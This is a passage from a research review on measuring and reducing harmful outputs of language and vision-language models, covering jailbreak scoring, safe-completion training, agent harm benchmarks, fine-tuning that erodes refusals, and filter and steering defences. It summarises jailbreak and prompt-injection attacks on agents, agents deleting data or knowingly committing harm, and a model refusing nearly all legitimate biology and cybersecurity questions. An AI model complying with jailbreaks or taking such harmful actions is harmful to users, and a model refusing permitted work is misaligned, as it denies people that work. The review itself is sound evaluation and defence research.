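The ranking depends on the severity numbers, and nobody knows how many minor crimes equal one major one. Many judges avoid the question by grading responses from 1 to 5. Averaging those grades counts the worst possible response as only five times as bad as the mildest, so model B could at most score as harmful as model A, however dangerous its ten failures were. A short scale can put responses in order, but its averages are a poor measure of how much worse one response is than another.

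### Scoring how much an answer helps

Several of the studies above used requests or a judge from StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built to replace yes-or-no scoring. They had tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4, and found that the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their judge is a language model that decides whether the response is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is:

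$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The two ratings are rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A response that does not refuse and gets 3 for specificity and 4 for being convincing scores $(0.5+0.75)/2 = 0.625$.

To test the judge, five people rated 1,361 responses from four text models, and their median rating was treated as correct. The errors below are on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

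| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harm scale | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

Besides exaggerating, the refusal-phrase rule correlated negatively with people's judgments, so the attacks it ranked highest tended to be the ones people found least useful. StrongREJECT's small average error is partly due to easy cases, since its error rose to 0.196 with the scoring instructions on responses that people considered at least partly harmful. It also produced many false positives on the attack responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

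A StrongREJECT score measures how fully the model answered, which is only one part of severity. A complete answer to a request for an insulting slogan can score 1, higher than the 0.5 given to a half-complete answer about a weapon. Souly and colleagues chose only questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour, so that publishing responses would not spread dangerous information. A full score on these questions therefore does not show that the attacker learned anything hard to find.

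They limited the benchmark to language models and consider it unclear whether it suits multimodal ones. *Counterfactual Neighborhood Risk Fields* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, uses a similar scale. Scores of 1 and 2 mean no usable help, 3 means partial help that advances the harmful aim, 4 means actionable help and 5 means exhaustive help. The judge flags empty or nonsensical replies separately, which would have been useful for the unlearned models that mostly produced irrelevant text. This scale also grades how much help a reply gives without measuring how much damage that help could do.

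### The jailbreak tax

An answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Few people can check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed text models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

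$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{jailbroken}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{original}}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy is the share of correct answers among only the questions that the jailbreak got the model to answer, so it measures answer quality separately from the success rate.

Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems before it was trained to refuse them. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request reduced this accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Nikolić and colleagues call this proportional loss the jailbreak tax. Reversing the refusals with further fine-tuning barely reduced accuracy, so the refusal training had not removed the model's ability to solve the problems. Across attacks, they found no clear relationship between the success rate and the tax.

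Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of these problems with a tax of 91%, and another gets answers to 20% with no tax. The first yields about 8 correct answers per 100 problems and the second about 19.

The arithmetic in the experiment is a poor stand-in for some harmful tasks, because a response can do harm without being correct. A threatening message doesn't have to be accurate to frighten someone, and wrong instructions for handling a dangerous substance can injure the person who follows them.

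Refusals of artificial subjects might also behave differently from real refusals. To check this, Nikolić and colleagues rewrote mathematics problems to mention harmful subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training made it refuse most of them. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%, much less than the largest drop on Llama.

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaking reduced the performance of larger Llama models by no less than that of smaller ones, but this has not held for newer systems. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average performance loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Developers of capable models therefore have little reason to discount a jailbreak success rate on the assumption that jailbroken answers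 will be poor.

### Rewarding safe completions

Refusal training can make failures severe because it teaches a model when to refuse but little about what a harmful answer contains. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model with refusal training, refused a suspiciously worded request but fully answered a neutrally worded request for the same information. The paper proposes judging the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request, an approach OpenAI used for GPT-5.

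Training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives the written safety policy with each request. It then answers in full, gives only general information, or declines and suggests alternatives. A judge discards unsafe answers, and the model in training learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

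$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as an explanation of the risk or a safe alternative. A detailed dangerous answer might have $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, which earns nothing. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.1, and a general overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ earns 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues describe this as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores also lets a gain in one offset a loss in the other. An answer with a mild violation, at $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$, would score 0.63, more than the safe overview. Whether this happens in practice depends on how strictly the safety model scores borderline answers.

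The controlled comparison used two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The other comparison was between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. In the test, a language model judged four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use requests, where the answer could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. On openly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same overall, but safe answers became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use requests and by ten on malicious ones.

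A second judge graded severity as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so a model could lower its figure by giving additional, mildly unsafe answers. This cannot fully explain the gap, because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers on these prompts, but its other advantages over o3 may explain part of it.

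The controlled comparison, which gives cleaner evidence, showed severity shifting in the same direction, although the model gave unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity slightly more often than before. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less severe, but a yes-or-no rate would show only that the model had got worse.

Human reviewers who had not read OpenAI's policy saw a similar shift. Three to five of them compared answers to prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. Safe-completion training therefore produced roughly a quarter fewer unsafe answers. It also produced a third fewer answers with the worst rating. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer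 more helpful 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

Yuan and colleagues report no test with images. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports one that uses disallowed combinations of text and images, but it scores answers only as safe or unsafe. GPT-5 Thinking did slightly better than o3 on this test, and OpenAI later found that GPT-5.1 Thinking had got worse on its self-harm prompts with images. Neither result shows how severe the failures were, so the evidence that safe-completion training makes failures milder comes from the tests without images.

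The GPT-5 card also gives a case where the severity of failures affects how to interpret their rate. The faster GPT-5 model violated the policy on sexual exploitation significantly more often than GPT-4o, but OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged them low in severity. That assessment is useful, though OpenAI was grading its own model.

### Severity as a training label

Severity fits the losses described earlier, given better labels. In Xu and colleagues' method, one could replace the judge's 0 or 1 with a severity score $v(y_i)$ between 0 and 1 and average it over the sampled responses:

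$$\hat h_X = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(y_i)$$

The predictor would then learn expected severity instead of jailbreak probability, and fine-tuning would push that towards zero with the same squared loss.

Severity labels make the sampling problem worse because the worst responses may be rare. Suppose one request gets a mildly harmful response, with severity 0.01, 10% of the time, and another gets a response with the maximum severity of 1, but only 0.1% of the time. Both have an expected severity of 0.001. Twenty samples will include at least one harmful response for 88% of requests like the first but only 2% of requests like the second, so the second kind will nearly always get a label of zero. Finding the most severe failures would require something like Angell and colleagues' importance sampling.

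### Harmless pictures with harmless questions

Severity scores still depend on a judge recognising a harmful answer. Suppose someone sends a photograph of a swimming pool and asks how to improve a dive. The photograph and diving tips are each harmless on their own, but if the pool is shallow, the right answer is a warning.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) presents SIUO, a benchmark of cases in which a safe picture and safe text can together lead to an unsafe answer. Its designers tested cases on GPT-4V and identified three abilities that a model needs. For example, when a user asks about diving technique and the picture shows a shallow pool, the model has to connect the question with the depth of the water, know that diving into shallow water can cause serious injury, and reason that a warning matters more than better technique.

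A benchmark made only of dangerous combinations would give a high score to a model that warned about everything. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) avoids this in MSSBench, which Ding and colleagues used in their ablations, by making half of its 1,960 pairs of picture and request safe situations and half unsafe. The pairs include 1,200 ordinary chat questions and 760 tasks for an assistant acting in a physical setting. GPT-4o classifies the responses as safe or unsafe, and the score is the share of correct responses.

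Before Ding and colleagues trained it, InternVL2.5-8B scored little better on MSSBench than a model that always helps. Their training cut attack success to nearly zero on their own test but improved the MSSBench score only modestly.

Separate checks on the picture and the text cannot solve this. Suppose there is a shallow pool and a deep one, and a second question, about games for a child who can't swim. Diving is dangerous in the shallow pool and the games are dangerous in the deep one, while the other two combinations are fine. Let a filter give each picture a risk score $f$ and each question a risk score $g$, and raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold $t$. To get all four cases right it would need

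$$f_{\text{shallow}}+g_{\text{dive}} > t,\quad f_{\text{deep}}+g_{\text{games}} > t,\quad f_{\text{shallow}}+g_{\text{games}} \le t,\quad f_{\text{deep}}+g_{\text{dive}} \le t$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of all four scores must be greater than $2t$, and adding the last two shows that it must be at most $2t$. No scores satisfy both, so the model has to process the picture and the question together.

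Newer benchmarks add more kinds of input. *MCBench* (2026) gives a model an image, an audio clip and a transcript of a spoken remark, and the model must judge whether the situation is safe. It pairs safe scenarios with unsafe ones, and the label depends on all three inputs.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) uses 14 open models, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, to audit the labels of existing benchmarks, including both parts of MSSBench. The models classify whether the activity would be safe in the pictured situation. This is easier than responding correctly to a request that doesn't mention safety, because the question prompts the model to look for danger. One of the test sets merges SIUO with MOSSBench, whose requests are harmless but look risky. If most of the safe cases come from one collection and most of the unsafe ones from the other, a classifier could score well by learning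 to tell the two collections apart.

Recent models also do poorly when the danger builds up over a conversation, as in the everyday exchanges that Deng and colleagues studied. VLGuard training did not help with those exchanges.

With better labels, the same losses could cover these cases, because each is still one response to one input. Xu and colleagues' judge was given only the response, so it would label the diving tips safe. A judge also given the picture and the question could label them correctly, and the predictor could learn from that label if the hidden states encode the combination of the two. Rong and colleagues' reward already depends on a label for the picture and text together.

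Choosing which responses to train towards is harder. Refusing to discuss diving is a poor answer even when the pool is shallow, because the person needs to know why the dive is dangerous. A loss that only lowers the probability of harm does not favour a useful warning over a refusal, so these cases also need written answers or a reward for helpfulness. The training set must also include safe combinations of image and text, or the model will learn to over-refuse.

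Harm can also be spread over several requests that are each acceptable alone, in which case it has to be measured across the whole series.

### Harm in what an agent does

When a model operates a computer, its output may be just a command or the coordinates of a click. Such output contains no harmful text for a judge to detect, and checking it against a list of refusal phrases does not show whether the action is harmful either.

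*MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) scores the predicted action instead. It tests nine vision-language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-VL-32B, on 1,083 task sequences in which the user's instruction is harmless but an attacker has tampered with material the agent sees. On websites, desktops and phones, an attack succeeds if the model's click would land inside an area the benchmark marks as malicious. For documents and videos, it succeeds if the generated content carries out the attacker's aim. A second measure also counts cases where the attack disrupts the agent's work without reaching its target.

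Scoring an agent's predicted click comes closer to measuring harm than judging its text does, but the click is a prediction about only one step. The score does not show what the click would have changed or whether the agent would have noticed and undone it.

*OSGuard* (2026) goes further and checks the state of the computer after a complete task. Its instructions are harmless too, and the danger comes from how the agent carries them out. For example, an agent told to free disk space might delete the only copy of a folder and then truthfully report that the space is free. *OSGuard* counts a run as unsafe if the agent breaks a constraint that a careful agent would have kept. It also includes a separate test of single actions, for programs that approve or block each step.

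*SEAM* (2026) combines this problem with that of the swimming pool. Its hazards, which include allergies and drug interactions, become visible only when the agent connects two harmless facts, such as an allergy mentioned in one place and a meal order in another. According to its subtitle, agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". If so, recognition is not the main problem, and labels that only teach a model to recognise hazards would leave much of the harm unprevented.

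*SEAM* also pairs each hazardous task with a harmless twin, which helps to separate caution from incompetence. Suppose one agent takes the harmful action in 30% of hazardous tasks and completes 35% of the twins, while another takes it in 40% and completes 90%. If each agent is as able to complete the hazardous tasks as the twins, the first does harm in about 86% of the hazardous tasks it is able to complete, and the second in 44%. The first agent's lower overall rate of harm comes mostly from its inability to complete tasks, and would rise as it became more capable.

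Greater ability does not seem to make agents safer. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), which also uses harmless instructions, finds that systems of several cooperating agents did better on a standard test of computer use without a matching improvement in safety. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests sequences of steps that each look legitimate but together cause harm. Attacks on Claude Code, a coding agent, succeeded 73.63% of the time when it ran on the model Qwen3-Coder. A result from a coding agent is weak evidence about models that work from screenshots, but judging steps one at a time is difficult in the same way for both.

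Existing losses could handle part of this problem. If a single click is plainly harmful given the current screen and the instruction, someone can label it, and a predictor could learn to estimate the probability of such a click from the hidden states, much as Xu and colleagues' predictor does for text.

Where the harm depends on a series of steps, the label belongs to the whole task:

$$\mathbb{E}[H] = \mathbb{E}\big[v(z_0, z_T)\big]$$

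Here $z_0$ is the state of the computer before the task, $z_T$ is its state after, and $v$ measures the damage. A predictor that reads the hidden states at the start would have to anticipate screens the agent has not yet opened. Reinforcement learning could use the final damage as a negative reward, but each training example would require running a complete task on a computer where the agent can do no real harm.

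A long task can also be likely to include a harmful action even when the rate per action is low. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 40% of tasks will include at least one harmful step. That step may be an irreversible deletion or payment, which the agent cannot undo by doing everything else correctly.

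## Later fine-tuning and defences outside the model

Safety fine-tuning works by changing the model's parameters, so later training that changes them again can weaken its protection. For example, a hospital that adapts a vision-language model to read scans would normally train it on questions and helpful answers, with no refusals. Even this harmless data can make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Later training does not weaken defences outside the model, such as an input filter, in this way, but they work only while the operator keeps them switched on.

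### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters after safety training and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ the loss on refusal examples. If later training moves the parameters by $\Delta$, the safety loss becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) + g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the curvature at $\theta^*$. Safety training has brought $g$ close to zero, so very small changes do little harm. The last term quadruples when the distance doubles, and ordinary training has no term that keeps it small.

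Harmless data may also push the model towards complying with harmful requests. If every training example has a helpful answer, the model can fit the data perfectly by always answering, a shortcut much like the opening words in VLGuard. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a harmful request are 4, so the model complies 1.8% of the time. If training lowers the log-odds of refusal by 3 for every request, the model will comply 27% of the time. A test at temperature 0 would miss this change because refusal is still the more likely response.

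Researchers first measured how later fine-tuning affects safety in text models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training Llama-2-7B-chat on school mathematics made it less safe. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on LLaMA-2 and Mistral succeeded more often after training on mathematics, sentiment classification or code, and even more often when the data included harmful examples.

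The loss of safeguards through later fine-tuning matters most for models with published weights, because anyone can train a copy that the developer can neither test nor withdraw. A company that keeps its weights private can repeat its safety tests on each customer's fine-tuned version before deploying it. Screening the customer's data for harmful examples is not enough, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards.

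### Losses measured in multimodal models

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested three models that accept speech. They fine-tuned each one on random samples from a set of harmless spoken questions, then played it harmful requests from two benchmarks, read aloud by a speech synthesiser. They used a classifier to judge the answers.

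| Harmful responses (%) | Before | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, AdvBench | 4.62 | 5.38 | 2.88 | 32.69 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, AdvBench | 7.69 | 13.85 | 18.27 | 24.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, AdvBench | 0.19 | 5.19 | 12.31 | 10.96 |
| Kimi-Audio, SafetyBench | 14.16 | 12.78 | 12.46 | 25.45 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SafetyBench | 11.71 | 19.60 | 21.83 | 24.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SafetyBench | 3.41 | 19.28 | 22.36 | 21.94 |

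The rate rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons. On AdvBench's 520 requests, Qwen2.5-Omni went from one harmful response to 27 after training on a quarter of the data. Kimi-Audio barely changed with the two smaller samples, but its AdvBench rate rose about sevenfold with the largest, so the damage probably depends a good deal on which examples are in the sample.

The audio encoders stayed fixed during this training, so the damage must come from the parameters after them. Roh and colleagues conclude that the tuned models still recognise harmful content but that their later layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. These models had inherited their refusals from text training, so the experiment does not show how well refusals learned from multimodal examples, such as VLGuard's, would survive.

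Training on harmless data does not necessarily repair a damaged model either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained on a narrow harmful dataset and then on harmless examples from BeaverTails-V. In one published example, a judge's misalignment score for an answer about an ordinary picture fell from 95 to 55, but the answer was still judgmental and stereotyped. One example cannot establish how common such partial recovery is.

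### Making the protection last

Roh and colleagues report two remedies that brought harmful responses close to zero. One is to select training examples that the encoder places far from harmful content, and the other is to add written safety instructions when the model is running. Both suit a well-meaning developer, but someone who wants a harmful model can leave them out.

*Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss as a case of forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, which trains a model on new tasks while preserving old abilities. A well-known method in that field, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

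$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mu\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $F_i$ is large for parameters that matter to the old ability. The penalty limits the quadratic term in the earlier expansion, but it also works only if whoever does the training agrees to use it.

Tamper-resistant training tries to remove that dependence before the weights are published. It applies the idea of adversarial training to later fine-tuning:

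$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta_a)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta_a$ stands for the parameters after a simulated fine-tuning run $a$. Each inner step is itself a short training run, which makes the method expensive. The protection also extends only as far as the simulated runs resemble real ones, so a longer run or different data could still defeat it, much as a larger pixel change can defeat ordinary adversarial training.

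### Checks before and after the answer

The simplest defence outside the model is a detector that checks each request first. Guo and colleagues used ordinary language models as the detector. It receives the written instruction but not the picture, and the vision-language model receives only the requests that the detector does not refuse. In a second version, they added a warning naming a kind of harm to look for, such as illegal activities.

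| Harmful requests that passed the detector (%) | VLSafe | FigStep | VLGuard, harmless pictures | VLGuard, harmful pictures | MM-SafetyBench, words in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 26.2 | 79.6 | 52.9 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with warning | – | 7.6 | 40.0 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.2 | 35.2 | 73.3 | 68.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with warning | – | 2.8 | 26.7 | 39.8 | 48.8 |

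The detector works well on VLSafe, where the harm is in the text, and poorly where the text and picture have to be read together. Giving the 8B detector a caption of each picture as well as the warning lowered the miss rate on VLGuard's harmless pictures only from 40.0% to 31.0%. The warning helps a lot, but the results with it may overstate how well the detector would work in a live system, because a test set has known categories of harm, whereas in a live system the warning would have to cover all of them at once.

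A detector leaves the answers to accepted requests unchanged. On two LLaVA-1.5 models, Guo and colleagues found that a detector balanced safety and helpfulness better than post-hoc VLGuard training, which made answers to VLGuard's harmless questions significantly worse according to GPT-4o. Zong and colleagues had found no consistent loss in a small human comparison. The detector's main drawbacks are memory use and delay, because an 8-billion-parameter detector more than doubles the size of a system built on a 7-billion-parameter model, and each accepted request has to wait for it.

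A system can also check the answer. ECSO, an earlier method, has the model assess its own answer without the picture and write a new one if the first seems unsafe. D'Incà and colleagues tested it on HADES, a benchmark that combines harmful pictures, jailbreak text and unsafe instructions. Refusals rose from 17.2% to 73.2% on Molmo2 but by at most about five percentage points on four other models. Such checks need extra passes through the model, and they fail when the model does not flag its own harmful answer.

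### Steering towards refusal

D'Incà and colleagues' own method, MARS, acts on the hidden states. It first subtracts $\mu$, the average hidden state for plain coloured pictures, then measures how far the input lies along the text refusal direction $d$, a vector of length 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the published equations reduce to

$$\bar h = \begin{cases} h + r\,d & \text{if } (h-\mu)\cdot d > 0\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

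where $r$ is the distance from $h-\mu$ to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text and one for refused text. An input only slightly on the refusal side therefore gets a full push, which could explain some of the over-refusal. During generation, MARS steers only the first token, since the opening largely determines the rest of the answer.

| Before → after steering (%) | Safe pictures refused | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe responses on HADES | Accuracy on MMMU-Pro | Unsafe videos refused |
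|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 37.4 → 82.1 | 26.5 → 26.6 | – |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 41.0 → 97.6 | 34.8 → 34.8 | 28.8 → 69.2 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 62.6 → 79.8 | 36.5 → 36.5 | 4.7 → 11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 92.0 → 99.6 | 39.3 → 39.3 | 28.8 → 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 91.2 → 99.8 | 35.6 → 24.5 | 26.2 → 78.2 |

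General accuracy did not fall for four of the five models. Qwen3.5 lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about pictures, which was almost a third of its accuracy. D'Incà and colleagues call this "modest over-refusal", which understates a loss of that size. When asked to caption harmless pictures, the same model refused only 0.6% of them, so that test did not reveal the problem. Because the video test contains only unsafe videos, it cannot show whether the steered models also refuse harmless ones.

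Subtracting $\mu$ is essential, because Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures without that step. MARS adds little computation, since it needs no training and no extra pass through the model.

A phrase-matching rule counted 88.3% of the steered InternVL responses on HADES as refusals, but Llama Guard classified only 79.8% as safe. At least 8.5% of the responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but were still classified as unsafe. Steering only the first token could cause this if the model opens with an apology and then complies.

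### Removing unsafe directions

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, remove directions from the hidden states instead of strengthening one. They looked for directions $u$ along which the hidden states vary much more for attacks than for ordinary inputs, by solving

$$C_m u = \lambda C_b u$$

where $C_m$ and $C_b$ are the covariance matrices for malicious and benign inputs. A direction with a variance of 8 on attacks and 0.5 on ordinary inputs has $\lambda = 16$, while one with a variance of 20 on both has $\lambda = 1$. The method, called CARE, removes the directions with the largest $\lambda$, separately for text and pictures. The printed formula removes them completely only if they are perpendicular and have length 1, which the calculation does not ensure, so the code presumably rescales them.

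| Attack success, before → after (%) | JailBreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Optimised images, toxic output | Optimised images, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.00 → 6.55 | 36.29 → 8.72 | 61.11 → 4.60 | 73.18 → 10.68 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.71 → 7.03 | 36.48 → 9.13 | 60.38 → 12.78 | 65.15 → 8.46 |

The optimised images in this table allow changes of up to 64/255. The LLaVA row should be read with caution, because another table in the same paper gives different figures, with a starting figure of 22.03% on JailBreakV and a final figure of 15.12% on the jailbreak images. The reduction on JailBreakV is 85% with one starting figure and 68% with the other. The last two columns also have the weakness of stored attacks, unless the attacker optimised the images with CARE running.

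Removing random directions hardly changed the attack success rate, so it matters which directions are removed. The choice of layer matters less than Fu and colleagues suggest. On Qwen2.5-VL, the average rate was 11.5% when they intervened on the middle layers, which they had identified as important for safety, and 12.1% when they intervened on the early layers.

CARE adds one projection step while the model runs. It lowered MM-Vet scores by 5.73% on Qwen2.5-VL and 3.16% on LLaVA-OneVision, though MM-Vet is a poor test of over-refusal.

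### Cleaning the picture

Image cleaning is a defence against pixel attacks. A common type of cleaner adds random noise to the picture, which hides the attacker's changes. An image-generating model then removes the noise, rebuilding the picture from what it has learned about ordinary images. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, cleaning largely cancelled the effect of optimised images, which noise training had not done.

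Cleaning images should do little against harmful requests written in them, because a good cleaner keeps words legible. Stronger cleaning may damage details that the model needs for ordinary questions, as may have happened with Xu and colleagues' altered images. The generator also has to process every picture, even though most are harmless, and an attacker who knows the cleaner can search for changes that it doesn't remove.

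### When failure rates multiply

It is tempting to combine two layers by multiplying their failure rates. If a filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model complies with 5%, the product is 0.5%. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{filter misses})\times P(\text{model complies}\mid\text{filter misses})$$

The second factor equals 5% only if the requests that pass the filter are no more likely than others to succeed against the model. They are usually more likely to succeed, because a good disguise can fool both layers. In the invented example below, the layers fail independently within each type of request.

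| | Share of requests | Filter misses | Model complies | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Disguised requests | 10% | 91% | 41% | 37.3% |
| All requests | 100% | 10% | 5% | 3.7% |

The true combined rate is more than seven times the product of the two overall rates. An attacker who sends only disguised requests succeeds 37% of the time. The two overall rates alone imply only that the combined rate is at most 5%, the smaller of the two.

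Shared failures are likely, since many safety models learn from similar data. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same mistakes on the same responses. Two layers that use different information, such as a text filter and a check on the finished answer, should share fewer failures, but confirming this requires running the same attacks through the whole system.

### What developers report about images

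Developers of hosted models usually combine safety training with filters, so a published failure rate may describe the model alone or the whole system. OpenAI distinguishes the two in its tests of the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5 by counting safe pictures and blocked unsafe pictures separately. If 1,000 harmful prompts produced 900 safe pictures, 90 unsafe ones that were blocked and 10 unsafe ones that got through, the failure rate would be 10% for the model alone and 1% for the whole system. These tests cover pictures the model makes, not answers about pictures users upload.

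For uploaded pictures, Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists these rates for OpenAI's models:

| Safe answers (%) | Hate | Extremism | Illicit content | Attack planning | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| o3 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
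| GPT-5 (main model) | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

These figures are second-hand, and the list leaves out whether OpenAI's filters were running and how many items were tested. Without the number of items, a score of 100% puts no upper limit on the failure rate. When OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a similar caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

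Developers' summaries for newer models mostly compare one model with another. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests, with fewer unnecessary refusals. In its summary of harmlessness tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the rate of harmless responses to single requests as slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's. Neither statement gives a separate rate for images.

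Anthropic's cards show how much the system around a model can matter. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests, but those tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on claude.ai than without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released with two levels of safeguards, so even a figure for "the system" is ambiguous unless the level is given.

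These safeguards also block legitimate work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of the tasks, and the system passed those to an older model.

Later versions may do better. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed within ten days. Comparing how the three handle harmful pictures would require testing each on the same inputs, with the filters off and then on.
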